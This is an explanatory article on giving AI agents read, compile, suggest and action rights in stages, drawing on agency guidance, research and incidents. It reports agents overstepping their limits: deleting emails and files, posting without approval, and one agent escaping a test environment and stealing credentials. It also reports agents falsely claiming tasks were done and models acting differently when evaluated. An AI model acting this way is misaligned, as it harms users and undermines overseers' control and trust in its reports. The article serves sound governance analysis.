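# Letting AI agents read, compile and suggest before they may act

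## What does it mean for an AI agent to read, compile and suggest before it acts?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and uses software tools over several steps to finish a task. Companies and public bodies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. Because an agent can change records, send messages or move money, whoever deploys it has to decide what it may do and when. A common approach is to grant rights in a fixed order, letting the agent first read information, then compile it, then suggest what to do, and only later make changes itself.

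### Agents, tool calls and permissions

A chatbot answers a question with text and the reader decides what to do next, while an agent works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent that plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until the task ends or it needs a person's input. In the post's example, an agent handles receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, finds the vendor and the amount, picks an expense category and submits the claim through the employer's system. If that system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before it tries again.

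The model in this loop produces only text. To look up an order, it writes a request, known as a tool call, and a program outside the model runs the request and returns the result as text. Hugging Face's *Actions*, a lesson in a beginners' course on agents, explains that the model writes its action in code or in JSON, a structured text format, and then stops so that the outside program can parse it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) also describes a predictive core that emits plans and tool calls, and an external runtime that executes the tools and enforces permissions. Because a request changes nothing until the outside program runs it, an organisation can block it before then.

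A permission is a rule about which tool calls may run and on what data. Gmail calls its permissions "scopes", and Google advises developers to request the narrowest scope possible. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each action to always run, need approval or stay blocked, so an agent may read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. Systems differ in how strictly they enforce permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and also examined five commercial agents. Deterministic enforcement, in which fixed rules decide whether a call runs, was prominent in the research literature but nearly absent from the commercial agents.

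### The four rights

An imaginary company uses an agent to handle 200 supplier invoices a day. A clerk used to compare each invoice with the purchase order and the supplier's record, then pay it or hold it back. The company can hand that work to the agent in four parts.

| Right | What the agent may do | What the invoice agent does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | See data | Opens the invoice, the order and the supplier record |
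| Compile | Combine data into a new document or analysis | Builds a table of mismatches, such as 52 units billed against 40 ordered |
| Suggest | Propose a specific change | Recommends paying or holding each invoice |
| Action | Make the change | Pays |

Many schemes merge the first two rights. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning agent deployments, has a level called "Assist" that covers retrieving, summarising and presenting information, with no mandate to recommend anything. Keeping the two apart is still useful, because compiling creates something new that can be wrong. A table that omits a mismatch misleads the clerk even though every record behind it is intact. (Reading carries dangers of its own, which need separate treatment.)

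A suggestion goes further than a compilation because it names a change. If the table shows twelve more units billed than ordered, the agent might suggest holding the invoice. Suggesting is easier to confuse with acting than with compiling. At the "Recommend" level of AI-GRACE, a person decides and also performs any consequential external action. One level up, at "Act with Approval", the person only approves and the agent performs the action, so the agent already has a conditional right to act. In the invoice office, a clerk working at "Recommend" reads "pay" and enters the payment at the bank, while a clerk working at "Act with Approval" clicks a button that releases the agent's own payment.

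*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out five levels of allowed autonomy and places the important dividing line at the third, where "failures become actions rather than advice". Below that level, a flawed output can still influence a human decision, but the agent does not change its environment itself. The paper predicts that most real applications will stay within the first three levels.

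### Hard cases

This depends on knowing what counts as a change. In *From Recommender to Actor*, Rashid (2026) treats that as a philosophical question about when a model's output stops being information and becomes an intervention in the world. The companion essay *When the Machine Starts to Act* turns Rashid's four criteria into plain questions: whether the system can change anything outside itself, whether it chooses its own method, how hard the effects would be to reverse, and whether anything of moral weight is at stake, such as people's rights or their trust.

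These questions work well for judging how serious an action is, but they are too lenient for deciding permissions. Correcting a supplier's telephone number is trivial and easy to undo, but it is still a change. Under a stricter test, a tool call needs an action right if it requests a change to anything outside the agent's private workspace, or if it will lead to such a change without a person deciding on it.

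When an agent fetches a web page, the server may record the visit in a log. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, classes a request as safe if its meaning is read-only, even if the server keeps logs or statistics, because the client did not ask for any change. By that reasoning, the agent has only read. But the classification describes only the request, and a badly built server can delete data in response to an ordinary page fetch.

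Labels on tools have the same weakness. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, lets a tool's supplier label it read-only or destructive. The standard's maintainers call these labels hints and warn that an untrustworthy supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. By default, the standard treats an unlabeled tool as able to make changes, possibly destructive ones.

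A draft email is a suggestion when it sits in a folder that only the agent uses, but it is a small action in a shared folder, where a colleague may mistake it for agreed text and send it. Limiting an agent to drafts can also be difficult, because one of the Gmail permission scopes that Google lists for add-ons covers both managing drafts and sending emails. A company that uses this scope but wants only drafts has to block sending by some other means.

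A pull request proposes a change to shared code for a maintainer to review before merging. Opening one is also an action when it starts other programs, as it often does. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from a software security non-profit, warns that review bots and automated build programs act on the content of pull requests while holding an organisation's secrets, such as passwords and keys. A malicious request can lead them to leak those secrets or alter the build.

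An invoice office is most likely to overlook the last case. Suppose the agent has no access to the bank and only writes "pay" or "hold" in a column. Months later, a colleague sets up a program that reads the column each night and pays everything marked "pay". The agent's suggestions now trigger payments, though nobody has changed its permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar scenario in which other agents gradually come to rely on a procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions implicitly. This magnifies the damage when an attacker gets in through a minor tool.

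Even when a person or policy has authorised a change, it may not take effect until later. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading order that waits in a queue after approval. New evidence then lowers the trading limit, but a separate program treats the queued order as settled and submits it anyway. Shajari proposes giving each approval a version number and checking that number again when the order takes effect. Whether an output is only a suggestion therefore depends on the systems that receive it, so the organisation has to reassess this whenever it connects a new one.

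### Authority and autonomy

An agent's authority is what it may do, and its autonomy is how far it may do it without asking. Shajari separates both from capability, which is what the agent is able to do, and from access to a system. The invoice agent's model could write a valid payment instruction on its first day, so it has the capability. A bank login would give it access. A company rule that it may pay only invoices under 500 euros sets its authority, and whether a clerk must confirm each payment determines its autonomy.

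Authority and autonomy can vary independently. An agent that pays small invoices unprompted has high autonomy but narrow authority. If it could pay any sum, but only after a clerk agreed, it would have broad authority and low autonomy. An agent that compiles mismatch tables overnight, unsupervised, is highly autonomous even though it has no authority to change anything.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. These levels don't measure how much harm the agent's actions could do. A manager who only observes an agent building tables runs a very different risk from one who only observes an agent paying bills. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a single autonomy level for a whole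 agent is of limited use, because the same agent performs both trivial and consequential actions. It recommends that developers document the permission, checkpoint and recovery route for each class of action. It adds that access does not imply authority, so an agent with access to a shared calendar should not cancel someone else's meeting. By the same logic, an invoice agent that can open the supplier record has no authority to change the supplier's bank details.

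### Staging and gating

People use "read, compile and suggest before acting" in two senses. The first is staging, which takes weeks or months. The company runs the agent without payment rights, watches how its suggestions turn out, and then decides whether to grant it more rights. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this approach under the name "progressive deployment", in which access and autonomy widen in phases and continuous evaluation informs decisions to expand or reduce them.

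The other sense is gating, in which the whole sequence takes place within a single run, perhaps in a few minutes. The agent reads, compiles and proposes, and the software holds each proposed change until a person or a program has checked it. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code works this way. It starts with read-only permissions and requests approval to edit files or run commands. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes more detailed rules in a platform for scientific computing. Agents there can inspect events, read logs, query documentation and edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking. Submitting a workflow requires approval. So does any write elsewhere in the user's home directory, because it could change the agent's own permission settings. The platform's developers have not yet moved any class of action to "autopilot", their term for acting without confirmation.

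Staging and gating fail in different ways. Under staging, the invoice agent has no bank credentials in its first months, so a careless click cannot release a payment the agent has prepared. Under gating alone, the agent has the credentials from the start, and the company's money depends on the clerk's attention and on software that never skips the prompt. If every invoice needs approval, the clerk faces 200 prompts a day. Staging gives no protection once the company has granted the agent the right to make payments. Many companies will want both, with a gate on payments when the agent first receives that right. The six agencies recommend both human approval for high-impact actions and phased deployment, and they insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary.

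### Least privilege, and what the ordering adds

Computer security has long had a rule, known as least privilege, that a program should get only the permissions its task needs. The six agencies consider strict adherence to it critical for agents. Their examples of excessive permissions are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of information security, describes a similar rule called "least agency", which is to grant the narrowest capability that still completes the task.

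Both rules take the task as given. An agent whose task is to pay invoices needs permission to make payments, and least privilege allows it that permission from the first day. Under the ordering principle, the company withholds the permission at first, even though the full task requires it. The company instead gives the agent the smaller task of advising on invoices, and a clerk does the rest.

Following the order doesn't guarantee least privilege either. An invoice agent that can read every mailbox in the company is still at the first stage, but it has far more access than it needs.

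The principle has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, an agent gets no action rights until it has a performance record. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) comes close to this, applying the idea to each skill separately. An agent starts in an observe-only state and cannot promote itself. The first promotion requires only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions, but every later one requires both evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded human authorisation. If quality degrades, the system automatically withdraws the autonomy. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) likewise lets an agent move from giving recommendations to working independently on the basis of demonstrated reliability "rather than assumptions of readiness".

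In the weak form, the organisation gives the agent few rights at first and widens them by kind of action. It may grant some action rights on the first day, where mistakes do little harm. PegasusAI Studio's free editing of project files fits this pattern. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study of software organisations, reports practices that fit it loosely. One organisation gave autonomous agents high authority to modernise old systems but kept major architectural decisions with people, while several safety-critical organisations confined AI to completing code within components that humans had defined. The interviews show that authority varied with the kind of work, but they are weaker evidence that anyone widened it step by step as the agent built up a record.

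The strong and weak forms differ even on small actions, such as whether the invoice agent may mark an invoice "under review" in the accounts system. Under the strong form, a clerk marks invoices until the agent has a track record. Under the weak form, the agent may mark them from the start, though permission to pay still comes last. The strong form is simpler to verify, because an auditor only has to confirm that the agent cannot change anything, directly or through another program. The weak form makes the agent useful sooner, but someone has to classify every action correctly beforehand, and a mark that looks like a mere label may trigger another program.

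## Where did this ordering come from, and who recommends it now?

The practice of handing work to machines gradually is older than language models. In 1978, engineers studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles described ten levels of it. In 2000, specialists in automation divided the work into stages much like read, compile, suggest and act. Six national cyber security agencies now recommend a gradual approach for AI agents, as do some researchers and consultants. Most of the recent advice is based on judgement, and the recommended order varies.

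### Ten levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could control underwater vehicles fitted with sensors and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of how deep they could safely work, and nobody could yet build a robot to handle varied jobs alone. Sheridan and Verplank's laboratory at MIT favoured a middle course called supervisory control, in which a computer ran the arm for short periods while a person planned the work, watched it and took over when necessary.

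Sheridan explains in his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the pair proposed their levels to counter a common belief that a system was either automated or not. The original table ran to three pages, and later authors usually print a condensed version. The table below paraphrases the condensed version and adds the nearest equivalent among an AI agent's rights.

| Level | What the computer does | Nearest right of an AI agent |
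|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts | None |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Compile, or a weak form of suggest |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Suggest |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Suggest |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Action, with approval |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Action, with a veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Action |
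| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Action |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Action |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Action |

For permissions, the most important boundary is between levels four and five, where AI-GRACE also separates "Recommend" from "Act with Approval". Level six is riskier than it sounds, because the invoice agent's payment goes out after, say, an hour unless the clerk objects, even if the clerk is away from their desk.

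Sheridan and Verplank were describing a range of designs, not recommending that a machine start with the least autonomy and gain more as it proved reliable. At about the same time, their laboratory was developing a computer-controlled arm that could take a nut off a bolt. The operator guided the arm through the job, recorded the positions as a list of commands and pressed a button to run them. After each turn, the computer pulled on the nut. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the thread and the computer turned it again. The arm acted without ever having suggested anything. This made sense because the operator had fixed every step in advance and could take back control by pulling on a stick. An AI agent chooses many of its own steps, so its owner cannot inspect them all beforehand.

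Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance on which one to pick. Sheridan replies in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the original report was never meant to give any, and he had already remarked in 2000 that people took the descriptions more seriously than expected. The scale is also limited as a guide to permissions because it starts where there are already options to choose between, so it covers almost none of the work of finding and combining information.

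### Four stages of work

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a designer could automate the gathering of information almost completely and still leave every decision to a person. The four stages correspond roughly to the four rights.

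| Stage | Nearest right | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Read | The stage can include moving a sensor, which is a physical change. A read right covers only seeing data. |
| Information analysis | Compile | The stage covers calculations and predictions that help an operator. An agent's compilation is often a document that other people reuse. |
| Decision selection | Suggest | The stage extends to a computer that decides without asking anyone. A right to suggest ends with a proposal. |
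| Action implementation | Action | The stage covers carrying out a choice, whoever made it. An agent's action right often includes making the choice. |

The last row, action implementation, is easy to overlook. A photocopier that sorts and staples is highly automated in action implementation but not at all in decision selection, because a person has already chosen what to copy and how. Nobody would want it to go through a period of only making suggestions first. People worry about AI agents because they combine choosing with acting, which the 2000 model separates by design.

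Language models also blur the earlier stages. An agent investigating why an invoice doesn't match its order has to decide which record to open next, so it is already choosing among options while it reads. Aircraft and control rooms usually have identifiable components for gathering data and for recommending a response, but in an agent the same model may do both within a few seconds, so the permissions on its tools have to separate the two.

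The stages also follow one another within a single task. They are more like gating than staging, since the model does not require a machine to spend weeks at one stage before a designer automates the next.

### What the 2000 paper advised for risky decisions

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to consider first how automation would affect people's workload, situational awareness and reliance on the machine, and what skills they might lose. Designers would then consider how reliable the automation was and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. For air traffic control, they favoured high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, provided that the automation was reliable. They accepted high levels of decision automation only for low-risk situations. In all other situations, the computer could suggest a preferred option to the controller but should not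 execute it.

This advice is the closest the older literature comes to the ordering for AI agents. It permits extensive help with reading and compiling, limits help to suggestions when the stakes are high, and leaves the action to a person. It also recommends that if a designer does automate risky decisions, a person should keep some part in carrying them out, as a last chance to catch an error.

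They defined risk as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. Suppose the invoice agent wrongly recommends paying 1 in 100 small invoices of 50 euros each, and 1 in 1,000 large invoices of 80,000 euros each. If every such mistake loses the full sum, the expected loss is 0.50 euros per small invoice and 80 euros per large one. The agent is ten times more accurate on the large invoices, but each carries 160 times the risk. Recording the agent's suggestions for a period can improve the company's estimate of the probability of error, but it can't reduce the loss from a wrong payment. A company that follows this reasoning might let the agent pay small invoices quite early but limit it to suggestions on large ones indefinitely.

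The paper also allows for cases in which a machine should act without waiting for a person. When a nuclear power plant detects a serious fault, its safety system lowers the control rods into the reactor automatically, because an operator might not respond in time. The paper's advice therefore depends on risk and on whether a person has time to make a useful decision, and is not a general rule that machines should act last.

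### The six cyber security agencies

The most authoritative recent statement for AI agents is the joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies issued in May 2026. It says that the phases of "progressive deployment" should, where necessary, confine an agent to restricted connections with other software or to an isolated test environment. This is meant to limit the initial risk until the people who run and use the agent understand its limitations. The usual argument for staging is slightly different because it concerns the agent's record, but staff also need time to learn about an agent that is new to them, even if it has an excellent record elsewhere.

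The agencies treat promotion as reversible. They recommend mechanisms for taking back autonomy and access after failures, such as automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly and a trust score that falls when its behaviour is anomalous. They also want developers to be able to restore a system to an earlier version known to behave well, though this does not recover a payment the agent has already made.

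It is less clear how much autonomy an agent should eventually have. The six agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and that an agent approved for these tasks must not be able to move into riskier activities by itself. Paying suppliers seems unlikely to qualify unless the sums are small. Read strictly, the guidance supports gradually increasing an agent's autonomy within low-risk tasks, but gives little support to a plan that starts with advice on invoices and ends with the agent in charge of the company's payments.

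The agencies also do not prescribe the sequence of reading, compiling, suggesting and acting, so an organisation could follow their advice by starting an agent on small, harmless changes. The closest they come to the four rights is recommending that duties be separated among agents through roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries and delegations that expire. They do not spell out what each role may do, but judging by their names, one agent coordinates, one gathers information and one makes changes.

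In the invoice office, a Reader might open invoices and supplier records without any access to the bank, while an Actuator held the payment credentials and never saw the suppliers' emails. This divides the rights among several agents at once, whereas staging grants them to one agent over several months, so an office could adopt the roles and still have an Actuator making payments from the start. The separation would also achieve little if the Actuator paid whatever the Reader told it to. The six agencies, whose procurement scenario depends on this kind of trust, ask for strict controls on what agents hand over to each other. They suggest approval by several agents for actions of moderate consequence, and want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high.

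The document is general guidance and isn't binding, although a government department or a power company might find it awkward to ignore its own national cyber security agency. The publishers disclaim liability for anyone who relies on it. They provide no data comparing phased deployment with any alternative, and illustrate their points with imagined scenarios. In one, a company gives an agent broad write access across its file system so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The scenario is a good argument for narrower permissions, but it doesn't show that the agent should have spent its first months only suggesting patches, since the insider could have waited until it was allowed to install them.

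Progressive deployment relies on evaluation, but the six agencies acknowledge that methods for evaluating agents are immature and that agents may behave differently when evaluated. They therefore advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. That advice is sensible, and it means that a good record alone should not qualify an agent to act.

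### An authority ladder for US federal agencies

In September 2026, FedScoop, a news site about government technology, published an opinion article by Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist who runs a consulting firm. *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* proposes a simpler scheme with three levels. Advisory AI reads approved information, analyses it and proposes outputs, while a person remains responsible for acting. Bounded agents take reversible actions inside tightly limited environments. Consequential agents can run code in live systems, reach sensitive networks, alter important records, communicate externally without review, or make decisions with legal or financial effects.

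Tsipursky's first level combines reading, compiling and suggesting, and he thinks agencies can deploy it broadly with ordinary controls on privacy, accuracy and human review. He would require more at the higher levels. A bounded agent should have short-lived credentials, only the privileges it needs, a full log of its actions and clear thresholds for approval. Before an agency allows consequential actions, he would require an independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, a quick way to revoke credentials and tested procedures for responding to incidents.

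He also suggests a document that many organisations could use, whatever order they prefer. Every agent the government buys would come with an "authority statement" listing its credentials, its access to networks and data, its rights to run code and communicate externally, and the actions it can take without human approval. Officials would then approve each increase in authority as deliberately as they approve access to sensitive systems. For the invoice agent, the statement would show whether "suggests payments" means that the agent has no bank login or only that someone has told it not to use one.

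The ladder is a nonbinding proposal by one consultant, Tsipursky, who supports it with the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the company's account, an autonomous agent in a cyber-capability evaluation escaped its test environment, stole credentials and kept finding new routes as defenders closed old ones, in a campaign of roughly 17,600 actions. The incident is evidence that excessive privileges and weak isolation are dangerous when an agent can try thousands of approaches. But the agent was being tested on its hacking ability and had not been moved too early from advising an office to acting for it, so the case supports Tsipursky's controls on the higher levels more than it supports the order of the ladder.

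Tsipursky's FedScoop article also cites an analysis that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in May 2026, after asking for outside views on AI agent security. Respondents broadly agreed that agents create new kinds of threat and that security worries hold back adoption. Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI and wants them to do so faster, argues that leaders will delegate more once they can see and stop what an agent does. His argument is plausible, but the consultation recorded opinions about the problem and did not test his solution.

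### Staged models in recent research

Academic proposals tend to have more steps. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages. "Assisted" agents recommend while people decide, and "collaborative" agents share decisions and tasks with people. Under "supervised autonomy", agents work independently within constraints and people review the results. The last stage is full autonomy, with human oversight at the level of policy. The paper came out in January, and a revised version followed in October as *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*. The revision renames the last stage "governed autonomy" and keeps monitoring, human intervention and rollback in place throughout. The two papers count as one recommendation because the same three people wrote both.

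Cheng and colleagues argue mainly by analogy with self-driving cars. Early driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. Cars then took on harder manoeuvres as engineers found unusual cases and drivers learned when to rely on the system. Cheng and colleagues expect AI agents to mature faster, because digital feedback arrives sooner and the physical risks are lower.

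The driving analogy supports only part of the ordering. Even an early system, adaptive cruise control, changed the car's speed by itself. Later systems changed how closely the driver had to watch and how much of the journey the car could handle. Driving is therefore a precedent for giving machines more autonomy gradually, but a poor one for withholding all action until a machine has built up a record of suggestions. It fits the weak form of the principle, in which an agent may take minor actions from the start, better than the strong form.

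The two papers also cite research on cooperation between people and AI. In one study, an augmented-reality assistant guided people through physical tasks such as cooking and battlefield medicine. Users succeeded more often, made fewer errors, and later did better without help. These results are encouraging for an assistant that advises, but they do not show what happens when an organisation lets such an assistant act, or whether giving it permission to act gradually works better than doing so quickly.

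The October paper illustrates the framework with an agent that answers customers' emails, which its authors state is neither a production deployment nor an empirical evaluation. A log from the example shows that design details can matter more than the names of the stages. The agent was configured to seek approval "after email is generated". A person had set this rule, as the six agencies advise, but a language model decided when it applied. The model read the progress records and judged that the condition had been met, which started the request for approval. If it had misread the records, the software might not have asked anyone.

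## Why should the right to act come last?

The argument for making an agent suggest before it may act has four premises:

1. A person can stop a wrong suggestion before it does harm.
2. Suggestions show, at low cost, how reliable the agent is.
3. That record predicts how the agent will behave once it can act.
4. Some actions are impossible to undo, so an early mistake can cost more than a delay.

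Reviewing an agent's suggestions is worthwhile when mistakes would be serious and the reviewer catches a fair share of them. The premise about prediction is the weakest. In several well-known accidents, the owner had told the agent to suggest or to ask first but had left it able to act, and the agent acted anyway.

### A person can stop a wrong suggestion

If the invoice agent recommends paying a bill twice, the money stays in the bank until a clerk agrees. If the agent makes the payment itself, someone has to get the money back. Whether the clerk's review is worth its price depends on four quantities:

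- *p*, the share of tasks the agent gets wrong
- *L*, the average loss when a mistake takes effect
- *d*, the share of mistakes the reviewer catches
- *c*, the cost of reviewing one task

When an agent acts alone, its mistakes cost *pL* per task on average. If a person reviews every suggestion, only the missed mistakes cause a loss, but each review costs *c*, so the total is *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c*. Review is cheaper when the loss it prevents, *pdL*, is greater than *c*, which means *d* must exceed *c*/(*pL*).

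Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent is wrong on 2% of invoices, a wrong payment costs 500 euros, a review costs 2 euros and the clerk catches 60% of the mistakes. Letting the agent act alone then costs an average of 10 euros per invoice. Having the clerk review its suggestions costs 6 euros, 4 for missed mistakes and 2 for the clerk's time. Review breaks even when the clerk catches 20% of mistakes, so even a rather careless clerk can save money. The result is sensitive to these figures, though.

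| Invented case | Acting alone | With review | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | €10.00 | €6.00 | 20% |
| The agent errs on only 0.5% of invoices | €2.50 | €3.00 | 80% |
| The company recovers most of each wrong payment and loses €80 | €1.60 | €2.64 | 125%, which is impossible |
| Waiting for the clerk adds €5 per invoice | €10.00 | €11.00 | 70% |

Being able to undo a mistake lowers *L*. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that a professor at the University of Chicago asked Anthropic's Claude to update page numbers and returned from lunch to find his syllabus and a year of lecture notes gone. The files were restored from Dropbox, so he had a fright and lost only some time. If an office can undo a mistake that easily, having a person check every step may cost more than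 the mistakes do.

Delay adds to the clerk's time in the cost of a review, *c*, because an invoice that waits in a queue may miss an early-payment discount. In the table's last case, the clerk still prevents an average loss of 6 euros per invoice, but the clerk's time and the delay together cost 7 euros.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. Its rule counts all errors left after review, including any the reviewer introduces. If the clerk wrongly holds 1% of the correct invoices and each late payment costs 50 euros, review costs about 0.50 euros more per invoice. The paper concludes that a single confidence threshold for everything is generally not the best policy, because losses and reviewers differ.

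*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that when a clerk can't check everything, the reviews should go to the cases with the largest expected saving. In the earlier example of 50-euro and 80,000-euro invoices, a clerk who catches 60% of mistakes prevents an expected loss of 0.30 euros by reviewing a small invoice and 48 euros by reviewing a large one. If each review costs 2 euros, the clerk should review only the large invoices, even though the agent gets the small ones wrong more often.

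The formula treats each mistake as separate, which is too optimistic. If the agent saves the wrong bank details for a supplier, every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this spreading effect to a similar cost model. In one of its examples, the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of a review, so under the simple formula no action would be worth reviewing. When errors can build on each other, the policy with the lowest cost is to review about a fifth of the actions. The model is conceptual and its numbers are illustrative, but it gives a good reason to keep reviewing some actions even when the expected harm from each is low.

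All of this assumes that the person who receives a wrong suggestion has some chance of rejecting it. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an engineer at Meta used an internal agent in March 2026 to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer publicly without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and staff had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, though a spokesperson said that no user data was mishandled.

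Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". Mann, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, described the same event as an agent taking action without approval. Mann is correct under the stricter test for action rights, because a post on a shared forum changes something outside the agent's private workspace. An agent that could only suggest would have shown its answer only to the engineer, who might have noticed the error or passed it on.

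The Meta case therefore doesn't refute the premise that a person *can* stop a wrong suggestion, because the formula already counts the mistakes that people miss. But it means that the benefit of review depends on the catch rate, which an organisation has to measure.

### Suggestions show how reliable the agent is

At an error rate of 2%, an agent handling 200 invoices a day makes about 80 mistakes in 20 working days. If it acts alone, those mistakes cost the company about 40,000 euros. If it only suggests and a clerk checks its work, the mistakes the clerk misses cost about 16,000 euros and the clerk costs 8,000 euros. The company was already paying a clerk to check invoices, so collecting a record of the agent's mistakes adds little cost.

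The record contains only the mistakes that the clerk noticed. If the clerk catches 60% of the 80 mistakes, the record shows 48, and the agent's error rate appears to be 1.2%. A manager who had decided to let the agent pay once its error rate fell below 1.5% would then do so too early. A month with almost no recorded mistakes is even harder to interpret, because the agent may be excellent or the clerk may have stopped reading.

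The company can still find out whether review pays for itself, since that depends only on the mistakes the clerk catches. If a mistake costs 500 euros and reviewing an invoice costs 2 euros, review breaks even when the clerk catches one mistake in every 250 invoices. To estimate the agent's true error rate, someone has to process invoices without seeing its suggestions and then compare the results with them. That costs more than review, but a sample of invoices is enough.

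Rare mistakes are a bigger problem. If the agent makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 invoices, a month of 4,000 invoices has roughly a two in three chance of containing none. A suggestion period is good at revealing frequent, moderate mistakes, but the usual reason for withholding the right to act is the risk of rare, disastrous ones.

A reviewer also needs to know the error rate to decide how carefully to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review another model's drafts. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check of 27 minutes was expected to save time when the error rate exceeded 4.5%. When told the true rate, the reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched close to that threshold. At 5%, where the expected time lost was almost the same for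 both choices, it checked every line in 54% of reviews. The experiment did not test people, who may react to error rates quite differently.

Another test in *Counting the Bandages* compared a weaker model whose drafts were reviewed with a stronger model working alone. The weaker model with review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. No errors escaped in either case. The test covered only 20 sets of documents, but it suggests that a company can sometimes buy a better agent for less than it would spend on checking a poor one.

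### The record predicts how the agent will act

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, said she had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). By her account, this worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the agent's working history, and her instruction was lost. The agent then deleted hundreds of emails while she ran to her computer to stop it. She admitted that the weeks of success had made her overconfident.

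Yue had followed the intent of this ordering. But the track record she relied on came from easier conditions than the real task, and "suggest only" was a sentence in the agent's instructions, which the software could lose. If the agent had been given read-only access to her mailbox, losing that sentence would at worst have led to some unwanted suggestions.

Experiments also give reason to doubt that models that behave well in chat will behave well when they can act. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, both in ordinary chat and with tools attached. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. An unsafe call might request protected data or omit a required authorisation. Adding safety reminders to the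 instructions narrowed the gap between chat and tool use in every model but did not eliminate it.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) had earlier found that six models sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through tool calls. They counted 219 such cases even when the models were given safety reminders.

Both experiments concern harmful requests, which an invoice agent should rarely receive. Gupta and colleagues also changed the wording of the requests when they added tools, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. The evidence on ordinary decisions is more reassuring. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated decisions with their subsequent actions. When two models explicitly labelled their decisions, their actions differed from the label in only 0.7% and 1.8% of cases. A cruder method, which searched the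 models' free text for a conclusion, had produced a mismatch rate of 22% or more, mostly because it misread the text.

These results are compatible. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, the agent stated its decision and acted in the same run, with the same tools, whereas Gupta and colleagues compared a chat with a separate run that had tools. The invoice agent's record should therefore be better evidence if the agent builds it in the real accounts system, with a payment tool whose calls the software blocks, than in a chat window.

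An agent may also behave differently when its circumstances change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models with good scores on ordinary safety tests misbehaved once they had autonomy and conflicting goals. It also describes a two-week trial in which several agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. A company should therefore compile the record from its own systems rather than from the agent's reports.

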